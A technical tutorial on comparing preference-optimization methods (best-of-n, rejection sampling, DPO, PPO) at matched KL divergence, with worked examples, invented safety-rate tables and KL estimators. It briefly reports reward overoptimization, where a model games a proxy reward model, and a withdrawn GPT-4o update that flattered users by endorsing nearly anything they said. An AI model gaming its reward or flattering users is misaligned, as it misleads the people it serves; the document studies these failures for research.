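# How to Compare Preference Optimization Methods Fairly at Equal KL Divergence

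## The four methods and the idea of comparing them at equal KL divergence

Preference optimization is a late stage of training a language model. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers, and then use comparisons between answers to push it towards what people prefer. Four methods for this last step appear often in the research: best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling, direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They need different data and different amounts of computing, but it is harder to establish whether they also produce different failures.

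Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on the same preference data. One of their datasets came from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote between the answers of two chatbots. On that data, the model's average score on two safety benchmarks fell from 91.8 before preference training to 79.4 after PPO and 67.3 after DPO. The larger drop may be due to DPO itself, or the DPO run may have moved the model further from where it started, in which case a PPO run that moved it equally far might have lowered the score as much. The scores fit both explanations because Ivison and colleagues held the starting model and the data equal, but not how far each run moved the model. Comparing methods at equal KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has moved, is an attempt to separate the effect of the method from the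 effect of the amount of optimization.

### The reference model, the proxy reward model and KL divergence

The reference model is the model every method starts from, usually one fine-tuned on demonstrations. How far each method moves the model is measured from this starting point.

The proxy reward model is a neural network trained to score answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, people or another language model mark the better one, and the network learns to give it the higher score. The score is a proxy because it stands in for human judgement and matches it imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water, and kept whichever answer a small reward model scored highest. Out of ten answers, it was "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it was a description of a tornado,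 with nearly four times the sponge's score. A much larger reward model, which stood in for the human judge, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, as Gao and colleagues point out, but averaged over many questions, true quality first rises and then falls with enough optimization against the proxy. The falling stage is called overoptimization.

It also happens in products. In *Lecture 9* of his post-training course, Lambert says OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. A reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards during reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's offline benchmarks looked good.

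KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the reference model's. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the trained model produces answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's probability. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. After training, the model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Answer A has become 1.8 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588. Answer B has become a fifth as likely, and the logarithm of 0.2 is −1.609. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the trained model gives each answer: 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with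 natural logarithms. An unchanged model has a KL divergence of 0, and a model that always answers A has 0.693, the maximum in this example. Real prompts have very many possible answers, most of them very unlikely under the reference model, so real models can reach far larger values.

The KL divergence depends on which model's outputs are used for the average. Averaging over the reference model's outputs instead gives 0.511 nats for the same two models, and an infinite value for a trained model that never answers B. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that averaging over the trained model's outputs captures movement into answers that were unlikely before, while averaging over the reference model's outputs captures the loss of earlier behaviour. "KL divergence" without qualification means the average over the trained model's outputs, because the training objective uses that version.

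### One objective behind two of the methods

That objective is to maximize reward minus a price on distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the price. PPO and DPO both derive from it: PPO climbs towards the maximum by trial and error, and DPO starts from a formula for where the maximum lies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give that formula:

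$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up according to its reward. In the two-answer example, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, a $\beta$ of about 0.46 produces exactly the 0.9 and 0.1 above. Halving $\beta$ moves A to just under 0.99 and raises the KL divergence from 0.37 to 0.63 nats.

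Two methods with the same $\beta$ can end at different KL divergences, so equal settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. The divergences would match if both methods optimized the same reward and reached the maximum, but neither condition can be assumed in practice. PPO uses an explicit reward model, while DPO uses the reward implicit in its preference pairs, and both usually stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not they have reached the maximum.

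### What each method does

Best-of-n is the simplest of the four. For each prompt, it draws $n$ answers from the reference model, scores them with the proxy reward model and returns the highest-scored one. Nothing is trained, so the "optimized model" is this procedure, and the distribution of the answers it returns has a KL divergence from the reference model. Every query requires $n$ new samples and a reward model to score them, which Rafailov and colleagues call impractical even for moderate $n$. The only setting that changes the KL divergence is $n$, and a short formula gives the value without measurement. Gao and colleagues, among others, also call this method rejection sampling.

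Rejection sampling proper adds a training step. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the stages as choosing prompts and training a reward model, generating several answers to each prompt, keeping the answers the reward model scores highest, and fine-tuning the starting model on them with the same loss used for demonstrations. The method needs the reward model and multiple samples only during training. Afterwards, the model generates one answer per query.

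The rule for keeping answers affects which prompts the model trains on. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer per prompt keeps one from every prompt. Taking the five best answers overall keeps two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6, so the model never trains on the fifth prompt. A stricter threshold or more samples per prompt moves the training data, and therefore the fine-tuned model, further from what the reference model typically writes. Extra rounds, each sampling from the model that the last round produced, usually increase this distance, and a higher learning rate or more passes over the selected answers can too. Developers can limit the distance by adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss; *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning with such a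 penalty, where a $\beta$ of zero gives the ordinary loss.

DPO consumes pairs of answers and the reference model, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the best model and solve it for the reward, which gives $\beta$ times the log of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, plus a term in $Z(x)$. They then assume that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the pairs:

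$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the dispreferred one is $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so both logs are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowers that of the other by 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss drops to 0.13, and further training on this pair can reduce it only slightly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is still 0.60, and the gap between the two answers must grow from 2 to 20 before it reaches 0.13. A small $\beta$ therefore allows a large KL divergence, but how large it gets in a given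 run depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

PPO needs the most inputs of the four methods: preference pairs to train the reward model, prompts, and new answers from the model throughout training. At each step, the current model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The algorithm then subtracts $\beta(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each score, so an answer that has become much likelier than it was under the reference model needs a higher reward to end up with the same score. A second network, the value model, predicts the score. The update makes answers that beat the prediction likelier and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model. GRPO, a newer relative summarized in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), drops the value model and instead compares each answer's score with the average for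 a group of answers to the same prompt.

The penalty $\beta$ and the number of steps affect PPO's KL divergence most. In the runs of Gao and colleagues without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early. The run settled at a lower KL divergence, but its true quality at any given KL divergence did not change. They add that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

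### From single runs to a KL frontier

Every saved checkpoint of a run is a point on a graph, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and a score on the vertical. A PPO run produces a series of points as it moves away from the reference model, and a second run with a different $\beta$ produces another series. Best-of-n adds one point for each $n$. A method's KL frontier is the best score it reached at each KL divergence.

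Rafailov and colleagues traced the frontier of reward against KL divergence on a small task, writing positive continuations of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 runs across several methods, giving PPO target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 and DPO a $\beta$ of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5, and measured reward and KL divergence after every 100 training steps. DPO's frontier lay above PPO's throughout, even when PPO could train on the true reward. Ivison and colleagues compared final models on eleven benchmarks and found PPO ahead of DPO by 0.7 points on average. These results are compatible because the tasks and models differ, and only the first comparison accounts for KL divergence.

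Two methods can be compared at equal KL divergence by reading the height of both frontiers at one value, say 5 nats. The comparison is sound only where both methods have points nearby, and beyond the last checkpoint of either one it is guesswork. Methods can also be compared by the KL divergence they need to reach the same reward. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which introduces variants of PPO that learn from comparisons between answers, does this on a summarization task, where DPO needed 25% more KL divergence than the better variant. In the same experiments, win rates based on reward matched GPT-4's judgments only after an adjustment for KL divergence, which is a reason to measure it alongside reward. *AlphaDPO* (2024) compares two DPO variants at four checkpoints each, which is enough to show whether performance falls as KL divergence grows but gives little basis for a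 reading at any exact value.

The frontier consists of the best-scoring checkpoint at each KL divergence, and the rate of harmful answers should be measured on that same checkpoint. Otherwise a method can get credit for the quality of one checkpoint and the harmlessness of another.

### How matching can reverse a verdict

The numbers in the table below are invented. They give the share of harmful requests that a model answers, for one PPO run and one DPO run from the same reference model.

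| KL divergence (nats) | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 3% | 7% (final checkpoint) |
| 10 | 6% | not reached |
| 20 | 14% (final checkpoint) | not reached |

At the final checkpoints, PPO looks twice as bad as DPO, 14% against 7%. At an equal KL of 5 nats, or of 2, DPO is worse by about a factor of two. Both comparisons are correct. The first is the one needed to choose which finished model to deploy, but it doesn't isolate what the algorithm does to a model, because the PPO run also moved four times as far in KL. The table doesn't show how DPO would behave at 20 nats. Only a longer DPO run, or one with a smaller $\beta$, could show that.

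Gaps of this size are realistic. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models from four training pathways with their baselines, and on some prompts the KL divergence ranged from single digits to hundreds.

A difference between methods can also disappear when they are compared at equal KL divergence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why reinforcement learning on a new task erases less of a model's earlier ability than supervised fine-tuning does. They plotted the loss of old ability against KL divergence on the new task. In a toy problem with images of digits, the points from both methods fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. In language models the figure was 71%. Their main measure of KL divergence averages over the original model's outputs, but the other direction predicted forgetting almost as well,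 at 93% in the toy problem. They then built a set of training labels for the toy problem that reached perfect accuracy with the least possible KL divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning. So the choice of algorithm mattered mainly through its effect on KL divergence. Similarly, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares six fine-tuned versions of one model, three trained towards secure behaviour and three towards failure, and their failure rates roughly line up when plotted against KL divergence.

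Neither study compared the four methods here, and forgetting is a different failure from giving harmful answers. There is also a direct objection. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advise against treating KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization two different algorithms have done. A comparison therefore has to begin by choosing the matching variable, with proxy reward and compute as the main alternatives to KL divergence. The rest of the work follows in this order:

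1. Measure the chosen variable for every checkpoint, and place best-of-n and rejection sampling on the same axis.
2. Tune each method with the same budget, since a badly tuned method has a frontier that sits too low.
3. Fix the training data, so that a difference between datasets does not pass for a difference between algorithms.
4. Choose a judge of quality other than the proxy reward model that the methods optimized.
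5. Choose safety measures on which the models still differ from one another.
6. Test whether the difference at equal KL is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

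## Choosing what to hold equal: KL divergence, proxy reward or compute

Four quantities could be held equal, and each allows a different comparison. Equal KL divergence shows which method does more good or harm for a given amount of movement away from the reference model. Equal proxy reward shows what else changed in two models that score equally well on what training rewarded. Equal win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline's) comes closest to addressing a user's question of which of two equally good models is more harmful. Equal compute shows what a developer gets for the same money.

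Compute is hard to equalize for these four methods because they use it at different times. PPO uses it once, in training, while best-of-n uses it on every query. Suppose a PPO run takes as much compute as generating ten million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per query, so it uses less compute than PPO for roughly the first 670,000 queries and more after that. Runs with equal compute can also end at very different KL divergences. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model had moved less in KL than a 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of PPO steps, and their best-of-n runs needed sixty times as many samples to reach about 10 nats as to reach about 6.

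### The case against KL

Gao and colleagues optimized the 1.2-billion-parameter model against proxy reward models of various sizes, with PPO and with best-of-n, and a larger "gold" reward model supplied the true score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

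Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ the strength of overoptimization. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Both curves rise to one peak and then fall. The derivative is zero at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. In an invented example, best-of-n has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, and reinforcement learning has $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.25$. Best-of-n then peaks at a gain of 1.00 at 4 nats, and reinforcement learning at 1.01 at about 16 nats. At 4 nats best-of-n leads by 1.00 to 0.85, but at 10 nats it trails by 0.66 to 0.99. The two methods can achieve nearly the same gain, but which one ranks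 higher depends on the KL at which they are compared.

The real runs had this shape, with PPO needing more KL both to improve and to overoptimize. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-n's gold score and later peaked higher.

Gao and colleagues advise against comparing algorithms by KL, for two reasons. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing either score. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

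A theorem from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, makes the point about unrelated changes exact for tasks where an answer either succeeds or fails. Among all models with a given success rate on a prompt, one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. It scales every successful answer up by one common factor and every failed answer down by another. Call it $\pi^{\dagger}$. For any other model $\pi$ with the same success rate,

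$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\dagger}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\dagger}).$$

The first term on the right is the KL divergence needed to reach the success rate. The second covers everything else that changed, such as phrasing, formatting or a preference for one correct line of reasoning over another.

Best-of-n uses little more KL than its proxy reward requires. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-n's win rate is nearly the highest possible for its KL. The paper also introduces a variant that draws a random number of answers per prompt. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, this variant comes within 0.007 nats of the least KL that could produce its average reward. Much of the extra KL in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs was therefore probably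 not needed to reach their proxy reward.

Even within a single algorithm, the choice of matching variable can change whether a KL penalty looks harmful. In Gao and colleagues' runs, penalized and unpenalized models had the same gold score at a given KL, but the penalized ones had a higher proxy score. The penalty therefore looks neutral when runs are matched on KL. It looks harmful when they are matched on proxy reward, because the penalized run then has a lower KL, which means a lower gold score before the peak. Gao and colleagues ran PPO mostly on default settings and warn that better tuning might change this result. It might also narrow PPO's gap with best-of-n.

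### The case for KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, borrow Gao and colleagues' set-up but compare algorithms at equal KL, which Gao and colleagues advise against. They don't hold compute equal, since methods that sample during training use more of it anyway, and they argue that KL measures drift from the starting model in the same way for every algorithm and setting. Proxy reward lacks that advantage when DPO is included, because DPO never uses the reward model that PPO and best-of-n optimize.

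A stronger argument for holding KL equal is that it predicts side effects. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy problem from *RL's Razor*, KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Total variation, another distance between output distributions, explained 80%, changes in the network's internal activations explained 52–55%, and the size of the weight changes explained 34–58%. Training on two arbitrary sets of labels gave different trade-offs between accuracy on the new and old tasks, but forgetting followed the same curve against KL for both. As Lambert remarks, this is surprising, because *RL's Razor* measured KL on prompts from the new task, and that KL still predicted losses on old tasks.

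One of their experiments comes close to the four methods here. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with four objectives:

- GRPO, the newer relative of PPO
- a simpler objective that amounts to sampling from the current model and fine-tuning on the correct answers, much like rejection sampling with constantly refreshed samples
- ordinary supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers
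- SimPO, a relative of DPO, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers

GRPO and the sampling objective reached the same accuracy as SimPO and supervised fine-tuning with much less KL divergence, and caused less forgetting. SimPO learns from incorrect answers but behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so learning from those answers made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to on-policy data, meaning samples from the current model.

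*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) comes to the same view using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its old tasks include two safety datasets. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model, which is one round of rejection sampling, reduced performance on old tasks more than GRPO did for a similar gain on the new task. Drawing fresh samples at the start of each epoch made this drop substantially smaller. Removing GRPO's KL penalty mostly had no effect, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

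However, training a model on its own samples does not guarantee that it stays close to its starting point. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which the model samples its own answers and learns, token by token, from a copy of itself that has also seen extra context such as the solution. After training on four domains in turn, the model's accuracy on tool use had fallen from 48.9% to 9.9%, while GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. The model's weights and answers had also drifted further than they did under GRPO. The explanation Wang and colleagues give for the forgetting assumes that it is linked to KL, so it is not separate evidence of that link.

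There is less evidence on safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on new tasks and found that safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as KL from the model before fine-tuning grew. Larger models lost less at the same KL, so a comparison at equal KL should also keep model size fixed.

*GFT* (2026), a later paper that proposes a fine-tuning method, treats the link as settled and uses average KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting, alongside benchmark scores. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions, and the reinforcement learning version kept more of its old abilities than the supervised version despite a *larger* KL divergence from the original. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads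 that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised version. However, Rojas Nunez and colleagues started their reinforcement learning run from the supervised model, and they measured KL on prompts from the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the new one. The result therefore doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, but it does show that the relation may not hold when KL is measured on different prompts.

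In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) found that three runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model had almost identical measured drift but kept 83%, 95% and 99% of their scores on two older benchmarks. Nie's measure compares word-level features of the outputs and may be too coarse to detect differences that KL would reveal, so the result is only limited evidence against trusting any single measure of distance.

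### What the same KL can buy

The smallest KL divergence that changes the probability of some behaviour from $p$ to $q$ is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers to some prompt, and training raises this to 10%. The KL divergence is 0.1 × log 10 + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14 nats. Training that raises the share of answers opening with "Certainly" from 50% to 76% gives about the same KL divergence, even though this change is harmless and the first one makes dangerous answers ten times as common.

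Changing the rate of a rarer failure takes even less KL divergence. Raising a failure's frequency from one answer in a million to one in a thousand adds about 0.006 nats, and eliminating a failure that occurs in 1% of answers adds 0.01. A model at 5 nats could have hundreds of changes of that size.

*TMS* (2026) proves that, for a score between 0 and 1, the average over the evaluation prompts can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The standard Pinsker's inequality gives a limit half as large, which is about 0.27 at 0.14 nats. The harmless habit, with its rise of 0.26, nearly reaches that limit. Beyond 2 nats, where many preference-trained models are by a wide margin, even the tighter limit exceeds 1 and so no longer constrains the score.

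Equal KL also favours methods that change irrelevant behaviour. Suppose two methods both raise the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 10%, and one of them also picks up the "Certainly" habit independently. The KL from the two changes adds, so that method finishes at 0.29 nats and the other at 0.14. To compare them at 0.14 nats, a researcher has to use an earlier checkpoint of the method with the habit, from before it had become as dangerous. That method then looks safer only because part of its KL came from a habit nobody cares about. PPO may benefit from this in comparisons with best-of-n.

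### Direction, length and prompts

"Equal KL" is incomplete until the researcher has fixed three further choices.

Matching on KL first requires choosing its direction. The figures above average over the trained model's outputs. Averaged over the reference model's outputs, the dangerous change has a KL of 0.07 nats and the harmless one 0.16, so two models that were matched no longer are. The KL for eliminating a failure altogether rises from 0.01 nats to infinity. Both directions predicted forgetting well in *RL's Razor*, but they aren't interchangeable for matching. Averaging over the trained model's outputs remains the better default, and it is also what the best-of-n formula gives.

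Length matters because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over sampled answers. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer accumulates 5 nats and a 300-token answer accumulates 15. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports KL per token, with most of its runs at or below 0.3 nats. At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 60 nats.

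Preference training often makes answers longer, so the choice between per-answer and per-token KL can change which checkpoints count as matched. If PPO writes 300-token answers at 0.05 nats per token and DPO writes 150-token answers at 0.10, their KL is equal per answer but differs by a factor of two per token. A model can also lower its per-token KL by adding filler that the reference model would have predicted anyway. If the comparison includes best-of-n, KL should be measured per answer, because best-of-n selects whole answers and its KL formula doesn't involve their length. Mean answer length and per-token KL should be reported alongside the per-answer value.

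Averaging over prompts can hide just as much. Suppose 90% of the prompts are ordinary and 10% are harmful requests. One method moves 5 nats on both kinds. Another moves 5.5 nats on the ordinary prompts and 0.5 on the harmful requests. Both average 5 nats, but the second has barely changed the model's behaviour on the harmful requests. The limit proved in *TMS* also applies only to the prompts on which the KL was measured. It is sensible to match KL on one fixed set of held-out prompts that resemble the training prompts, and to report the KL on the safety prompts separately.

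### KL is also a result of training

The choice of method partly determines the KL divergence, so holding KL equal removes any effect the method has *through* KL. In the toy problem from *RL's Razor*, that effect accounted for nearly all of the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A comparison at equal KL would therefore show the two methods causing about the same amount of forgetting, even though they cause different amounts when trained to the same target accuracy.

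Matching can also select unusual runs. If PPO reaches 10 nats midway through a normal run, but DPO reaches it only with a tiny $\beta$ and many passes over the data, a comparison at 10 nats is between an ordinary PPO model and an overtrained DPO model. Readers can spot this if the paper reports the settings and number of steps for each matched checkpoint.

### Reporting two axes

The best remedy is to report the failure rate against both KL divergence and quality. Shenfeld and colleagues did something similar for forgetting. They trained dozens of models per method, plotted accuracy on old tasks against accuracy on the new task, kept only the models within two points of the best trade-off, and drew a curve through them. They plotted forgetting against KL separately.

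For the four methods here, win rate under an independent judge is a better measure of quality than proxy reward. Proxy reward works well for comparing PPO, best-of-n and rejection sampling when they share a reward model. But DPO hasn't optimized against that model's mistakes, so its answers may be better than PPO's at the same proxy score.

The table adds invented win rates to some of the invented checkpoints from the previous section.

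| Checkpoint | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, early | 5 | 56% | 3% |
| PPO, middle | 10 | 63% | 6% |
| PPO, final | 20 | 66% | 14% |
| DPO, final | 5 | 63% | 7% |

At 5 nats, DPO answers more than twice as many harmful requests as PPO. At a win rate of 63%, DPO answers 7% of them and PPO 6%. So DPO does more harm per nat, but it also improves the answers more per nat, and a user choosing between equally good models would have little reason to prefer either. A researcher who compared the two only at equal KL would have called DPO the more dangerous algorithm, while one who compared them only at equal win rate would have found almost no difference.

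A drawback of matching methods on quality is that a method can reach the same quality twice. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward of best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the same win rate can occur before the peak and again after it, at a higher KL divergence and possibly with far more harmful answers. The checkpoint to use is the one before the peak, which has the lower KL divergence.

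## Estimating the KL divergence of a trained model

Matching checkpoints at 5 or 10 nats requires a KL value for each checkpoint, but nobody can compute that value exactly because its definition sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible answers of 20 tokens alone, and answers have no fixed maximum length. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the sum has infinitely many terms, and that the exact calculation is hard even for some models far simpler than neural networks. Researchers therefore estimate the KL divergence from answers sampled from the trained model.

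### The plain estimate

KL divergence is an average over the trained model's outputs, so the average over a random sample of those outputs estimates it without bias. For each sampled answer $y$, the researcher runs both models over the text and takes the log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$k_1(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

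The sum on the right is over tokens because a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the earlier ones. The average of $k_1$ over the sample is the plain Monte Carlo estimate.

A single $k_1$ value can be negative. In the earlier two-answer example, where training raised answer A from 50% to 90%, $k_1$ is 0.588 for every sampled A and −1.609 for every sampled B. The average over many samples approaches the true KL of 0.368, but about one sample in ten is negative. A negative value means only that the model produced an answer that training had made less likely. The average of a handful of samples can be negative for the same reason.

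Longer answers give noisier estimates because $k_1$ adds one random term per token. If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add, so the estimate for an answer four times as long has twice the standard deviation. For example, if each term has a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, the estimate for a 300-token answer has a standard deviation of about 12 nats. Correlation between the terms can make the standard deviation grow faster or more slowly with length.

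### Two estimators that are never negative

John Schulman proposed two alternatives in 2020, and many reinforcement learning libraries now include them. With $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$, the three estimators are

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of a single sample in the two-answer example, for a model that has barely moved and for the 90% model.

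| | Trained model gives A 60% of the time | Trained model gives A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.020 | 0.368 |
| $k_1$ | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 0.368 ± 0.659 |
| $k_2$ | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.285 ± 0.337 |
| $k_3$ | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

The squared form, $k_2$, has low variance but a bias that grows with the distance between the models. The bias is negligible at 0.02 nats, but at 0.37 nats the estimate is a fifth too low. On whole answers the error can be much larger. Suppose the log ratios are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 10 nats, which is the true KL divergence. Their variance must be about 20, because $\rho$ averages 1 over the trained model's samples, so $k_2$ averages (100 + 20)/2 = 60 nats.

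The third estimator, $k_3$, has no bias. It adds $\rho-1$ to $k_1$, and this term averages zero because summing $\pi\cdot\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ over all answers gives 1. The added term is a control variate: it tends to be high when $k_1$ is low, so their fluctuations partly cancel. Near the reference model, they cancel almost completely. Further away, $\rho$ gets so large for the suppressed answers that the correction overshoots, and $k_3$ is slightly noisier than $k_1$ in the right-hand column.

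In a real model the overshoot can be severe. Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews as the reference, trained a copy with DPO to write positive ones, and drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the plain estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Applying $k_3$ to whole answers gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large standard deviation came from rare negative reviews that were likely under the reference model but very unlikely under the trained model, which makes $\rho$ enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing $\rho$. When they scaled the correction term optimally instead of using it in full, the standard deviation returned to 0.16, the same as with no correction.

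Libraries usually apply $k_3$ to each token and sum the results, which is less risky than applying it to a whole answer because the ratio for one token is rarely extreme. For whole answers, $k_1$ is the safest of the three estimators.

### Using the whole vocabulary at each position

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and $k_1$ uses only the probability of the token that the sampler picked. Amini and colleagues use all of them. The procedure is:

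1. Sample an answer from the trained model.
2. At each position, take both models' probabilities for every possible next token, given the same preceding text.
3. Compute the exact KL divergence between those two distributions.
4. Add up the values over all positions, including the one where the answer ends, and average over the sampled answers.

As a formula, the value for one answer is

$$k_{\mathrm{RB}}(y)=\sum_t\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

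where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The subscript stands for Rao–Blackwellization, the statistical technique of replacing a random quantity by its average given something already known. The known part is the text so far. The variance of one token's log ratio has two sources, the choice of preceding text and the choice of the token itself, and taking the exact average over the token removes the second source. The variance of each position's term therefore cannot rise. Nor can the estimate be negative, because every term is itself a KL divergence.

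For whole answers, the guarantee is weaker than Amini and colleagues state. Their proof treats the positions of one answer as though each came from a separate, independent answer, which leaves out correlations between positions. In a two-token example, the trained model opens with A or B with probability 1/2 each, and the reference model with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. After A, the models agree. After B, the trained model always continues with C, which the reference model does with probability 1/3. The plain log ratio is then log 2, or 0.69, on both paths, so $k_1$ has no variance. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate does vary, from 0.14 after A to 1.24 after B. Cancellation this exact is contrived, but the example shows that Rao–Blackwellization is not guaranteed to reduce variance for whole answers, so the reduction needs to be checked.

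On the film reviews, Rao–Blackwellization reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11 with one answer per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The first reduction halves the variance, which is about the same effect as doubling the number of answers. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate was also the most stable across individual prompts.

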